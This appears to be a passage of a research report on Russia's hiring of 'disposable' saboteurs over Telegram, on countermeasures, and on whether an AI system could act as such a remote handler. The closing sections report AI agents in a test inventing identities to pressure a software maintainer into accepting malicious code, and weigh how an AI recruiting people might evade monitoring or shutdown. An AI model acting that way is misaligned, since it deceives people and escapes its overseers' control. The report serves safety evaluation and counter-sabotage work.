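Kannik's phrase suggests that the method is wasteful but survives because it is cheap. Others think that counting failures misses the purpose of the attacks. Marta Tuul, a spokeswoman for Estonia's security service, told OCCRP that an attack does not have to destroy much to succeed: "It is enough for society to panic and doubt the functioning of the state." In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska argues that even failed attacks create fear, use up security resources and test how governments respond.

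Good evidence shows that attacks use up resources. Poland sent thousands of soldiers to guard infrastructure after the explosion that damaged a stretch of railway track. Cargo companies and aviation authorities changed their security procedures after three parcels caught fire. Estonia put 17 people on trial over a campaign whose known results included damaged monuments and the vandalised cars of a minister and a journalist. In these cases, the countries attacked spent far more than the recruits earned.

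The evidence on fear is weaker. An attack, even a failed one, can frighten people, but only if they hear about it and don't take it for an accident. EL Money, who hired Lavrynovych, seems to have understood this when he complained that the news was quiet. Fear also has to influence people in the way Russia wants. Kannik thinks the aim is to help parties that would stop supporting Ukraine, but people who believe Russia is attacking them may just as easily vote for more weapons. CSIS lists such a backlash among the drawbacks of covert attacks.

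So far, sabotage seems to have done more to provoke a backlash than to achieve Russia's aims. The IISS concludes that it has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine or made any European government abandon its support. European defence spending rose by about 12% in 2024 and again in 2025, though the war itself explains much of that increase and sabotage only part of it. Edwards and Seidenstein, in *The scale of Russian sabotage operations against Europe's critical infrastructure*, had already judged that Russia was failing in its main aim, but they also found that European governments had struggled to agree on a response. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, describes the operations of Russia's local recruits in Ukraine as largely symbolic, with no significant effect on the war effort.

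The method may work best for symbolic jobs. In Paris, two Moldovans painted Stars of David on buildings for a foreign handler, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread the pictures online. Such jobs need no special skill, and the photograph that proves the work was done also serves as propaganda. They can succeed without making people afraid of Russia, and work better if people blame their neighbours. A warehouse fire, by contrast, has to destroy something useful or change a government's mind, which is much harder to do for a few thousand dollars.

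Moscow keeps paying for more operations, which is the strongest reason to think it values the results. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the people who run the campaign also report on it to the Kremlin, and they have the same reasons to exaggerate as a recruit who sends in a video of somebody else's fire. Even when a recruit is arrested, an officer can present the news coverage as a success.

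## What police, banks and platforms do against it

Officers in Moscow are hard to discourage because they can report even an arrest as a success. Governments have more influence over the people and companies that a handler depends on, and Germany has started with potential recruits. On 2 September 2025 the BKA and the country's three intelligence services launched the campaign "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" (Don't become a disposable agent). They want social media users to turn recruiters down and report them.

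The police warned that recruits are "used" and then "thrown away", and that spying can bring ten years in prison, Newsday reports. The warning about being thrown away may be more persuasive than the threat of prison. "Money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents," according to a RUSI commentary (Euractiv, *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe*, 2026). If recruits are motivated by money, telling them that the handler may cheat them should work better than appealing to their loyalty. It would work less well on someone like Roman Lavrynovych, whose handler had paid him for small jobs before refusing to pay for a fire.

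It is hard to tell whether the campaign has worked. More reports could mean that more people recognise a suspicious offer, or that recruiters are sending more offers. A fall in the number of disposable agents would be better evidence, but federal prosecutors don't record which suspects were disposable agents. In Ukraine, 285 children whom recruiters approached have gone to the police with their parents to report it, though a campaign may not have prompted them.

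RUSI recommends campaigns for recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers, including some at the places where recruits exchange cryptocurrency for cash. It also suggests rewards for reporting recruiters. Someone short of money might prefer a small reward from the police to a larger sum from a handler who may never pay. But with millions of adverts on Telegram, anyone could find one to report, so the police would have to pay only for information that helps an investigation.

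### Closing the channels

Telegram spokesman Remi Vaughn told OCCRP in September 2024 that the company normally removes properly reported content within an hour. He also said that no EU authority had ever used the official route to report the channels that advertised Privet Bot, the account that recruited Dylan Earl. Those adverts had been appearing for about a year. Vaughn had an interest in blaming the authorities, but if he was right, Telegram's fast removal procedure made no difference in this case because no authority had used it.

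Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced a crackdown on the day the reporters sent their questions. A year later, RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* described a video that urged Russians abroad to become heroes. The video was signed in the name of Russian military intelligence and directed viewers to a recruitment bot on Telegram.

Some networks open a second outlet before they lose the first. Davis (2025), in *A Russia-linked Telegram network is inciting terrorism and is behind hate crimes*, describes how the people behind Direct Action, the fake British far-right group, kept adding accounts, channels and chats for months. On 8 February 2025 they announced an "allied" group with chats in Russian and English. Tell MAMA, a British organisation that records anti-Muslim incidents, reports in its briefing *The Risk of Foreign Influence on the UK Far-Right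 and Anti-Muslim Hate* (2026) that the original channel later became inaccessible.

Winning back a lost channel's audience can take more than six months. A Telegram channel known for publishing police leaks had more than a million members when it disappeared in April 2025. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports that its owners opened a new one, which had about 350,000 followers by October, and that Telegram then blocked that one too.

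A similar loss would hurt a channel like Grey Zone, whose 550,000 subscribers had chosen to follow it, much more than it would hurt recruiters who post adverts in other people's job chats. When Telegram closes a recruiter's account, the readers stay in the chat, and the recruiter can reach them from a new account the same day.

Telegram blocked 707,970 groups and channels in the first eight days of November 2026, including 2,963 linked to terrorism, according to company figures reported in *С начала ноября Telegram заблокировал свыше 707 тысяч групп и каналов* (Лаврентьева, 2026). The figures do not give a separate total for the recruitment of saboteurs, so they do not show how much of it Telegram misses.

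Telegram has missed easier targets, including Kremlin-backed media outlets that publish under their own names and are on an EU sanctions list. A researcher quoted in InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026) checked 27 of these outlets and found that Telegram had blocked at least one channel for only 16 of them.

Closing a recruiter's contact account may disrupt recruitment more than deleting adverts. Most of the roughly 10,000 identical adverts posted on 12 May 2026 told applicants to write to the account called Jan Pol. If Telegram had closed that account, those adverts would have been useless, and the recruiter would have had to open another account and advertise again.

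EU law may also give regulators more power over Telegram than they now use. The company reports 41 million monthly users in the EU, just below the 45 million threshold for stricter duties under the Digital Services Act, such as independent audits. RUSI cites expert estimates closer to 75 million and wants regulators to audit the company's figure. Ukrainian military intelligence told UNN that Russian recruiters also use WhatsApp and Discord, so stricter rules for Telegram alone would not be enough.

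### Stopping the job

Police may still be able to stop a job after a recruit has accepted it. RUSI reports that Polish authorities have pursued a growing number of arson cases since 2023 and disrupted many attempts before they were carried out, including a plot against an American-owned paint factory in Wrocław. In July 2026, according to Lrytas, officers on the Serbian-Hungarian border detained two people who were allegedly preparing sabotage in Germany for Russian intelligence.

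Accounts differ on how often authorities stop these attacks. Militarnyi's *Russian Intelligence Uses Former Wagner Group Recruiters for Sabotage in Europe* reports that authorities now detect and prevent most sabotage attempts. The first ICCT and GLOBSEC study counted 21 foiled attacks out of 110. Both could be right, because security services keep some foiled plots secret and a list based on public reports would miss them. But officials also have good reason to make this kind of sabotage look futile, so the lower figure deserves more trust, since outsiders can at least check it case by case.

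Tip-offs can come from people who don't know they have seen a spy. A railway worker caught the boys in Chernihiv, and someone at a courier warehouse probably found the parcel in the case of the Russian activist Igor R. After the explosion on the Warsaw–Lublin railway line, the Polish government announced plans for an app that would let the public report suspicious activity.

Police who are watching a recruit have to decide when to step in. Waiting can produce stronger evidence, as it did when Vladimir Verhovsky collected a handgun, but it is more dangerous when the recruit is carrying a bomb that a handler may be able to set off remotely.

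Officers can also pose as recruits. Reporters have already done so and got past the vetting. One recruiter wanted a Ukrainian organisation's office in Riga burned, and showed Vot Tak's reporters photographs and a video of the building. Police could have used these to protect the office and look for whoever had filmed it. OCCRP's reporter learned less, because his recruiter wanted him to suggest the target.

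False applicants also use up recruiters' time. LRT (2026) reports that one recruiter complained to Vot Tak of getting 100 to 150 messages a day. If police officers sent a third of those messages, he would have less time for applicants who might actually commit arson.

Fear of a trap can put off real applicants too. When new accounts in British far-right chats offered £2,500 for burning a police car in August 2024, some members suspected the police or intelligence services. Davis found no sign that anyone accepted. Tell MAMA found that linked accounts were offering £4,000 the following month, which suggests the lower offer had attracted few people.

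Police gain the most when a real recruit changes sides. In 2018, Ukrainian police announced that the journalist Arkady Babchenko had been shot dead in Kyiv. The next day, he appeared alive at a press conference. The man hired to kill him had gone to Ukraine's security service, the SBU, which staged the murder and arrested the intermediary. This was before the current wave of hiring on Telegram, but handlers still rely on photographs and news reports as proof that a job is done, and a security service can stage both. The SBU could arrest the intermediary because he was in Ukraine, whereas a handler in Russia would have lost only his money and the job.

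### Following the payment

Laken Pavan, the Canadian teenager hired for reconnaissance in Poland in 2024, received about $600 in Bitcoin, probably from an FSB handler. Analysts traced the money partway back but could not identify the sender. Pavan still needed cash, and RUSI considers the exchange of cryptocurrency for cash the most vulnerable point in the payment chain. To make that exchange, a recruit may have to deal with a business that can ask who he is.

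The three saboteurs in the case attributed to the GRU each received about $1,000 in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, from the same broker's wallet. Analysts traced the funds to what was probably a business in Ukraine that exchanges cash for cryptocurrency. The handler may have used the same broker for convenience, but the shared wallet gave investigators a link between the three recruits. This account comes from someone in the blockchain tracing industry, which sells such analysis, so the case may be one of the industry's better results.

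Screening payments for sabotage is difficult because a payment of $600 or $1,000 looks like rent or money sent to a relative. Suppose a crypto exchange handles a million payments of about this size in a month, and ten of them are for sabotage. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary payments would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Staff would have to examine more than 100 innocent customers for each saboteur they found.

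The objection holds for searches by amount, but the analysts in the GRU case searched by sender. Once the police know which wallet paid one saboteur, they have reason to look at its other payments, however small. Those payments are only leads, since the wallet may belong to a broker who also has many honest customers. The search also usually starts late, because authorities typically identify a handler's wallet only after an arrest, as RUSI found.

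RUSI's recommendations to banks and crypto firms are mostly meant to make such links easier to find. It wants small exchanges and cash desks to do the basic identity checks the law already requires, and to use wallet identifiers that investigators can audit. It also wants banks and crypto firms to share suspicious patterns with one another and with financial intelligence units, the government offices that analyse reports of suspicious payments. Finally, it recommends faster procedures for freezing wallets.

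Identity checks seem the most useful of these, because they attach a name to a payment even if nobody finds it suspicious at the time. Sharing patterns will probably help less with one-off payments. Banks can catch money mules partly because their accounts keep receiving and forwarding money, but a saboteur may get only one transfer.

Tracing payments rarely prevents a recruit's first attack, since handlers usually pay afterwards, if at all. But handlers use many low-level agents more than once, so tracing could prevent a second attack. It could also lead investigators to other recruits paid by the same handler.

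### Whether long sentences deter recruits

RUSI argues that penalties are often too light to deter anyone. In its example, a man who burns a paint factory near a refinery and a major river might face only a minor arson charge, although the fire could have spread and poisoned the river. This criticism is fair in some cases, but the men who burned the Leyton warehouse received sentences of between seven and 17 years.

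Longer sentences may not help much, however. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research on ordinary crime in 2013 and concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. A recruit who thinks he has a 5% chance of being caught and getting five years expects to lose three months on average. Doubling the sentence raises that to six months, while convincing him that the chance is 50% raises it to two and a half years. Publicising arrests may therefore deter recruits more than raising maximum sentences.

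It also matters what the recruit believes he is doing:

| What the recruit believes | What a long sentence can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| He is committing a crime for a foreign state | Deter him, if he expects to be caught | Dylan Earl |
| He is committing a crime for an unknown client | Deter him from the crime, but any extra punishment for serving a state or terrorists will come as a surprise | The men Earl sent to Leyton |
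| The job is legal | Nothing, unless a warning makes him suspicious | Vasily Kovacs, by his own account |
| She is helping to catch a criminal | Very little, because she thinks she is on the side of the law | The girl in Kharkiv who planted a package |
| Refusing will bring something worse | Compete with the handler's threat | The girl in Ternopil blackmailed with photographs |

Warnings like the German one could make the extra punishment less surprising. Someone who has seen the campaign knows that an anonymous client may be a foreign intelligence service, even if the advert contains nothing political.

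Long prison sentences can also help the handler. A recruit who has burned one car and expects ten years has a strong reason not to go to the police, and the handler can threaten to expose him if he refuses the next job. Promising leniency to recruits who come forward early would weaken that threat. But it might also make a first job seem less risky, so the promise would work best if recruits had to help stop a further attack to qualify.

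The available trends do not show whether prison sentences deter recruits. British and Israeli courts imposed some very long sentences between October 2025 and September 2026, while the IISS found that Russian sabotage in Europe rose by 16% over roughly the same period. But Russia decides how many attacks to order, and there might have been more without the sentences.

Prices might be a better test, because handlers should have to offer more if recruits become more afraid. Lavrynovych's price list included £2,000 for burning a car in spring 2025, and UNN gives a range of $1,500 to $3,000 for jobs in the EU in November 2026. That doesn't look like a large rise. But a handler who doesn't intend to pay can promise any amount, so prices are also weak evidence.

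### The handler's weakest step

The task itself seems to be the hardest step for a handler to protect. He can replace an advert or an account from abroad, but somebody has to go to the target, where local police can arrest them, often with the handler's messages on their phone. Arrests on the way to the target, or beside it, stopped Murillo in Romania and the teenager Vlad in Ukraine. There is no comparable case in which closing a channel or freezing a wallet has been shown to have prevented a particular attack, although such successes would be harder to see.

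A handler may lose very little when an attack is foiled. RUSI warns that arresting one recruit can leave the recruitment channels, payments and intermediaries in place for the next one. The case of the three saboteurs suggests that investigators could do more damage by using each arrest to find the wallet used to pay the recruit, then looking for other people paid from it. They would have to start tracing the money immediately, but RUSI reports that some investigators regard financial analysis as a delay.

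## What the cases show about an AI system as the remote principal

As far as anyone has shown, EL Money only sent messages, named targets and paid for some smaller jobs in the north London fires. He never met Roman Lavrynovych, and the jury convicted Lavrynovych without learning who EL was. An AI system can also send messages, so the cases bear on the common argument that such systems are safe because software has no body and can't set fire to anything.

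This reason is an inability argument, the claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a given harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. The evidence is usually a test that the model fails. The lack of a body is a simpler reason, and people often leave it unstated. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, writes that earlier researchers assumed AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) could not do physical tasks, or would need advanced robots to do them.

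### The argument in steps

The argument from human principals to AI systems has three premises:

1. In the cases, principals far from the target got physical acts done with messages, money and information about the target.
2. Those things were enough, so nothing else the principals had was essential.
3. An AI system can supply the same things.

If all three are true, an AI system without a body can get physical acts done.

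The first premise alone supports a more modest conclusion, that lacking a body doesn't by itself prevent a system from causing a fire. The opposite view assumes that whoever causes a fire has to be there, and one fire ordered from another country refutes that assumption. The system may still be unable to cause a fire for some other reason, such as having no money to hire someone. Its access to money is a better guide to whether it could cause one than its lack of a body.

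The two conclusions also need different amounts of evidence. A single well-documented case is enough to support the modest one. Most of the cases are public because police caught somebody, so they are a poor guide to how often remote hiring works, and therefore to how often an AI system would succeed.

### What the principals supplied

The first premise fits some cases better than others, because several principals, or people working for them, supplied something extra.

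| Case | Known contribution besides messages, money and target information |
|---|---|
| Leyton fire | None |
| Starmer fires | None |
| "Dios" fires | Flights and accommodation |
| Parcel plot | Incendiary devices that somebody had to build |
| Ukraine | In Ternopil, photographs from a hacked phone, used for blackmail |
| Israel | For Vladimir Verhovsky, a handgun that somebody left in Modiin |
| Sweden | Guns, which other hired people fetched |
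| North Korea | The programmers' own work |

The two sets of London fires support the premise best. The need for flights and rooms doesn't weaken it much, since people book them online every day. The guns are harder to assess because somebody had to carry them, but that person could be another recruit following instructions, like the girl who fetched the weapon for the shooting in Västberga. That only works where guns and people willing to move them are already available, as they were in Sweden.

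The parcel plot is the clearest exception, because messages, money and target information may not have been enough to carry it out. Nobody has publicly identified who built the devices, so it isn't known whether a stranger could have been hired to build them.

Money mattered less than the premise suggests, at least for a single job, because much of the incentive was a promise of payment. Lavrynovych and the Ukrainian teenager Vlad burned vehicles for fees that their handlers never paid in full, and Verhovsky had received little before he allegedly collected the gun. But all three handlers had paid for something smaller first, so a principal with no money would probably find it harder to keep recruits.

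### How little recruits knew about the handler

Many recruits never found out who was paying them, and some never asked. Luis Murillo said he flew to Romania without knowing whom he was working for. Elimelech Stern kept working for "Anna Elena" after hearing that it didn't matter which side's protests he went to.

Dylan Earl's lawyers told the court that a chatbot had groomed him. His handler was probably a person, but Earl had seen only text on a screen, and he would likely have done the same things if software had written it.

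Handlers also checked the work on a screen, through videos and news reports. An AI model would have had as much trouble as EL telling from Petro Pochynok's two-second film of the burning Toyota whether the job was done.

At Leyton, the recruits also brought in their own contacts, which made up for what the handler didn't know about people in London. The handler was abroad and couldn't judge whom to trust with an arson in south London, but he didn't need to, so being unable to make that judgement wouldn't by itself rule out a machine in his role.

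A model would have one clear advantage over a human handler. Most conversations with applicants come to nothing, so the hours a handler can spend answering messages limit how many recruits he finds. A model can hold many conversations at once and doesn't need to sleep.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) lists encrypted messaging among the slow and difficult ways to find accomplices, and describes a marketplace where AI agents can hire people directly as the new danger. The cases suggest that messaging apps are already fast enough, since the Leyton team came together in about a day.

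### What models can do and what they need access to

Current models already do much of the handler's desk work. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models. Such a bot has to keep strangers interested over many messages, which is also a large part of a recruiter's job.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a more elaborate example from Russian espionage. A hacking group went after more than 20 organisations, using Claude to research targets, send deceptive emails and monitor which break-ins had succeeded. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt them without waiting for a person. Humans still chose the targets. The case shows planning, adaptation and many simultaneous contacts, but all of it took place on computers.

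There is strong evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions, but little evidence that they can persuade people to commit crimes. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites research in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than human experts who had an incentive to do well. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has studied persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Getting someone to risk prison is much harder than changing their mind about a policy. However, recruiters rarely have to change anyone's mind, because they post adverts and wait for people who are already willing.

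Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so the case is weak evidence about whether a model could recruit someone who had no such plan.

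Models have also tried to enlist people without being told to. In December 2025 the UK government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour, but some did the following July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security exercise that month. In ten of them, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer of public software to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

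AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It could not establish how far the agent believed its situation was real. According to Levy and colleagues, AISI has since built a test for this behaviour with a simulated internet, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar tendency to deceive people.

The agent needed a person to do something it couldn't do itself, and it tried to get that person to do it. A remote principal does essentially the same thing, though here the act was approving code and the agent offered no money. The maintainer's refusal is only mildly reassuring, because the agent had to persuade the people in charge of one project, whereas a recruiter who advertises to thousands needs only one to agree.

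Other parts of the job depend on what a system can access. Krook notes that an AI agent can hire workers through an online platform only if a user gives it payment details or a login. Accounts seem to be a weaker barrier than money, since the agent in AISI's test created its own false identities online.

| Part of the handler's work | Do current models do it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in many languages | Yes | An account to write from |
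| Planning, and changing the plan | Yes, in hacking operations | Information about the target |
| Many contacts at once | Yes | Platforms not closing the accounts |
| Talking a stranger into arson | Not shown | How willing the stranger already is |
| Paying a recruit | Yes, on platforms for hiring people | Somebody's money and payment details |
| Running a network for months | Not shown | Freedom from oversight |

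The third premise is therefore true of messages and often of target information, much of which is public. Whether it is true of money depends on the system.

### How human recruiters use AI

Police and security agencies have begun to report that recruiters use AI, but mostly in general terms. According to Fortune (2026), Europol said AI-powered bots had boosted terrorist recruitment and promoted terrorist ideologies. Recruiting someone to a cause differs from hiring them for one paid job, although the first messages may look similar.

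The *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, from EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme against organised crime, is closer to the cases here and covers criminal groups in Latin America, the Caribbean and the EU. The study found that AI reduces the cost and skill needed for recruitment, helps recruiters write in other languages, and lets them profile and approach more people. Most of the tools are ordinary commercial ones. The study describes recruitment with no human involved as "nascent but already credible". Its summary cites the arrests by Europol's task force on violence as a service, but doesn't say how many of those recruits had dealt with an AI system.

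Britain's MI5 has caught potential attackers using AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). In the same speech, MI5 chief Ken McCallum said 1,000 Russian officials had been expelled, but he discussed Russia's resulting reliance on proxies separately from AI. A service short of trained officers would have an obvious use for software that can do a handler's work. This is a reason to expect such use, but it doesn't show that it has happened.

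Russia's FSB says that Ukrainian services recruited young Russians through a dating chatbot on Telegram (Novinky's *Ukrajinská rozvědka rekrutovala mladé Rusy přes seznamovacího chatbota, tvrdí FSB* (2026)). The word "chatbot" is weak evidence of an AI system, because it can also describe a simple profile-matching program or menus like the ones Privet Bot showed applicants before a person took over.

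European intelligence services are testing an AI tool to help recruit long-term sources rather than disposable agents. Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) reports that the tool picks out people inside Russian services who might agree to spy, using data from a Moscow university that trains military intelligence officers. Long-term sources have to be selected carefully, a step that recruiters of disposable agents mostly skip.

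In RUSI's *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, Ahana Datta Fasel argues that AI agents could make Russia's sabotage and other disruption cheaper and more persistent. She writes that there is no evidence that Russia is already using autonomous agents to run a coordinated campaign that tests NATO's reactions. This doesn't rule out more modest uses, such as translation, for which Earl already used Google Translate. But there is no confirmed public case of an AI system hiring a saboteur or a gunman by itself.

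### What a state has that a model may lack

The second premise is the weakest of the three. The principals in these cases had several advantages that an AI system may lack, and some of those advantages were probably essential.

State funding is the most obvious difference. One fire may cost very little, but the network that Vot Tak followed posted millions of adverts and had to pay recruiters, and Dios bought plane tickets for people who might never do the job. A model with a few hundred dollars might manage one crude act, but it could hardly afford to fail as often as Russia does.

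The principals were also mostly safe from arrest, as Oemis Romagoza still is in Russia, but a model on a company's servers is within reach of the company and its country's courts. Krook worries that nobody would be responsible for a crime that an AI agent organised, since software can't have a guilty mind and the people it hired might not know they were taking part in one.

This gap in responsibility is smaller for arson, because nearly all the arsonists knew they were committing a crime. The jury in the Starmer case could convict without knowing who or what EL was. Drivers and parcel senders are more likely to be innocent, so if software had hired them, there might be nobody to prosecute.

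The most important difference between a human officer and an AI system is probably what happens after exposure. RUSI's commentary describes Russia as willing to tolerate some exposure, and an officer who loses a recruit, or even a Telegram account, starts again. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes might lose everything the first time somebody noticed. In AISI's incident, staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

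A low success rate that Russia can tolerate could be ruinous for an AI system that is shut down the first time it is caught. To illustrate with invented numbers, if two in every 100 approaches to strangers end in a completed job and one in every 100 leads somebody to shut the system down, the system has a two in three chance of completing a job before it is shut down. If five in every 100 approaches lead to a shutdown, that chance falls to less than three in ten.

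However, a shutdown depends on somebody noticing, and police might not. They never identified EL, and if EL had been a machine, they might not have discovered that either. The developer is better placed to notice, because every message from a model it hosts passes through its servers. Anthropic detected and disrupted the Russian hacking group and many other users. But it also describes attackers who used a stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks, and AISI's agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, three days before the alert.

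Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and its developer doesn't monitor those copies and can't switch them off. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap may differ for recruiting, but the conversation involved hardly requires the newest model.

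Humans' ability to judge recruits seems a less important advantage, because the handlers in these cases often judged badly. Privet Bot accepted a reporter's fake identity document, and Verhovsky's handler sent him to the home of a retired bank employee. There were exceptions, such as the recruiter in Kharkiv who won over a reluctant girl by appealing to her honesty. Handlers with better judgement may also be missing from the record because their recruits didn't get caught.

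Most of the tasks were crude. Burning a parked car takes no training, and the recruits needed little instruction. The parcel plot was a longer job and required someone who could build the devices. The cases are therefore much better evidence about whether an AI system could get someone to burn a van than about whether it could cause a disaster.

Most of these objections apply to an AI system acting for itself, and they are much weaker if a state or a gang is the principal and uses the system as its handler. The state then supplies the money, tolerates the failures and protects its officers from arrest, while the model writes the messages. The developer could still notice and cut off the user, but a state can avoid that by running an open-weight model. The cases therefore support a considerably stronger inference about misuse than about an AI system with aims of its own.

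### What safety documents say about enlisting people

Writers on AI safety have paid some attention to persuasion, mainly as a way for a model to escape its supervisors' control. Levy and colleagues note that Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 names social engineering (manipulating people into giving help or access) as a possible factor in several of its main risks. They add that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions persuasion-based threats in its *Frontier Risk Report* but does not explore them.

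Their own five scenarios are set inside AI companies. In one, an AI system persuades a security engineer to help steal a model. They asked eight experts to rank the scenarios by risk, and nearly every scenario received every possible rank, largely because the experts disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be. The experts' doubts about persuading a company engineer, who has training, colleagues and a job to lose, don't easily apply to an unemployed man in a Telegram job chat who has already said he will take any work.

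According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the safety frameworks of developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concentrate on finding dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold can cover harm done through hired people, but only if those who set it have considered what a model could get others to do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence of AI abilities that could undermine human control, but judges current abilities insufficient for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This is compatible with the argument from the cases, because a system could be capable of hiring a few arsonists and still be far from capable of causing a loss of control.

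### What an evaluator may infer

For crude acts such as arson, the cases refute the argument that an AI system can't cause physical harm because it has no body. Evaluators should therefore give that argument no weight for such acts. The system may still be harmless, but the developer has to show this in some other way.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that as AI systems grow more autonomous, it becomes hard to argue that a system is safe because it lacks certain affordances, or means of acting, since it might acquire them without its deployer intending it. Hiring people to act on its behalf is one such affordance, and the cases show how cheaply a principal can do this.

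*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a sound inability argument requires. A red team, thinking like an attacker, first lists ways users or AI systems could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them. The developer then tests the model on tasks that stand in for those strategies, and the model must fail them even after training designed to help it succeed. The red team must also be about as good at thinking of strategies as the users and AI systems it imitates. A red team that never considered hiring strangers has missed a method that several governments and gangs already use.

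This standard concerns what the system could do if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions, so a developer can't answer that they would notice and shut the system down. That may be an excellent reason to think the system safe, but it is a control argument, an argument that something prevents a capable system from doing harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a control argument that includes the claim that nobody will steal the model's weights. Anyone who relies on monitoring, or on withholding money and accounts, also has to defend claims like that.

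A developer could still try to prove inability by testing whether a model can recruit people, but such tests are hard to do well. Testers cannot hire real people to commit arson, and simulated recruits may not behave like real ones. A harmless errand is easier to arrange, but a model that can get someone to photograph a warehouse may not be able to get anyone to burn it. Success on the errand would not settle whether the model could recruit someone for sabotage, though repeated failure would be fairly good evidence that it could not, provided that the model was really trying.

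The cases don't show that a particular model would recruit anyone, or would succeed if it tried. Human principals wanted these fires, so the cases can't show what a model will aim for. They also reveal little about harms that require rare skills or materials. If a developer argues that its model can't cause such a harm because hardly anyone has the necessary expertise, a warehouse fire in Leyton doesn't refute that argument. The evaluator should ask whether the model could supply the expertise itself, or find and persuade one of the few people who have it.
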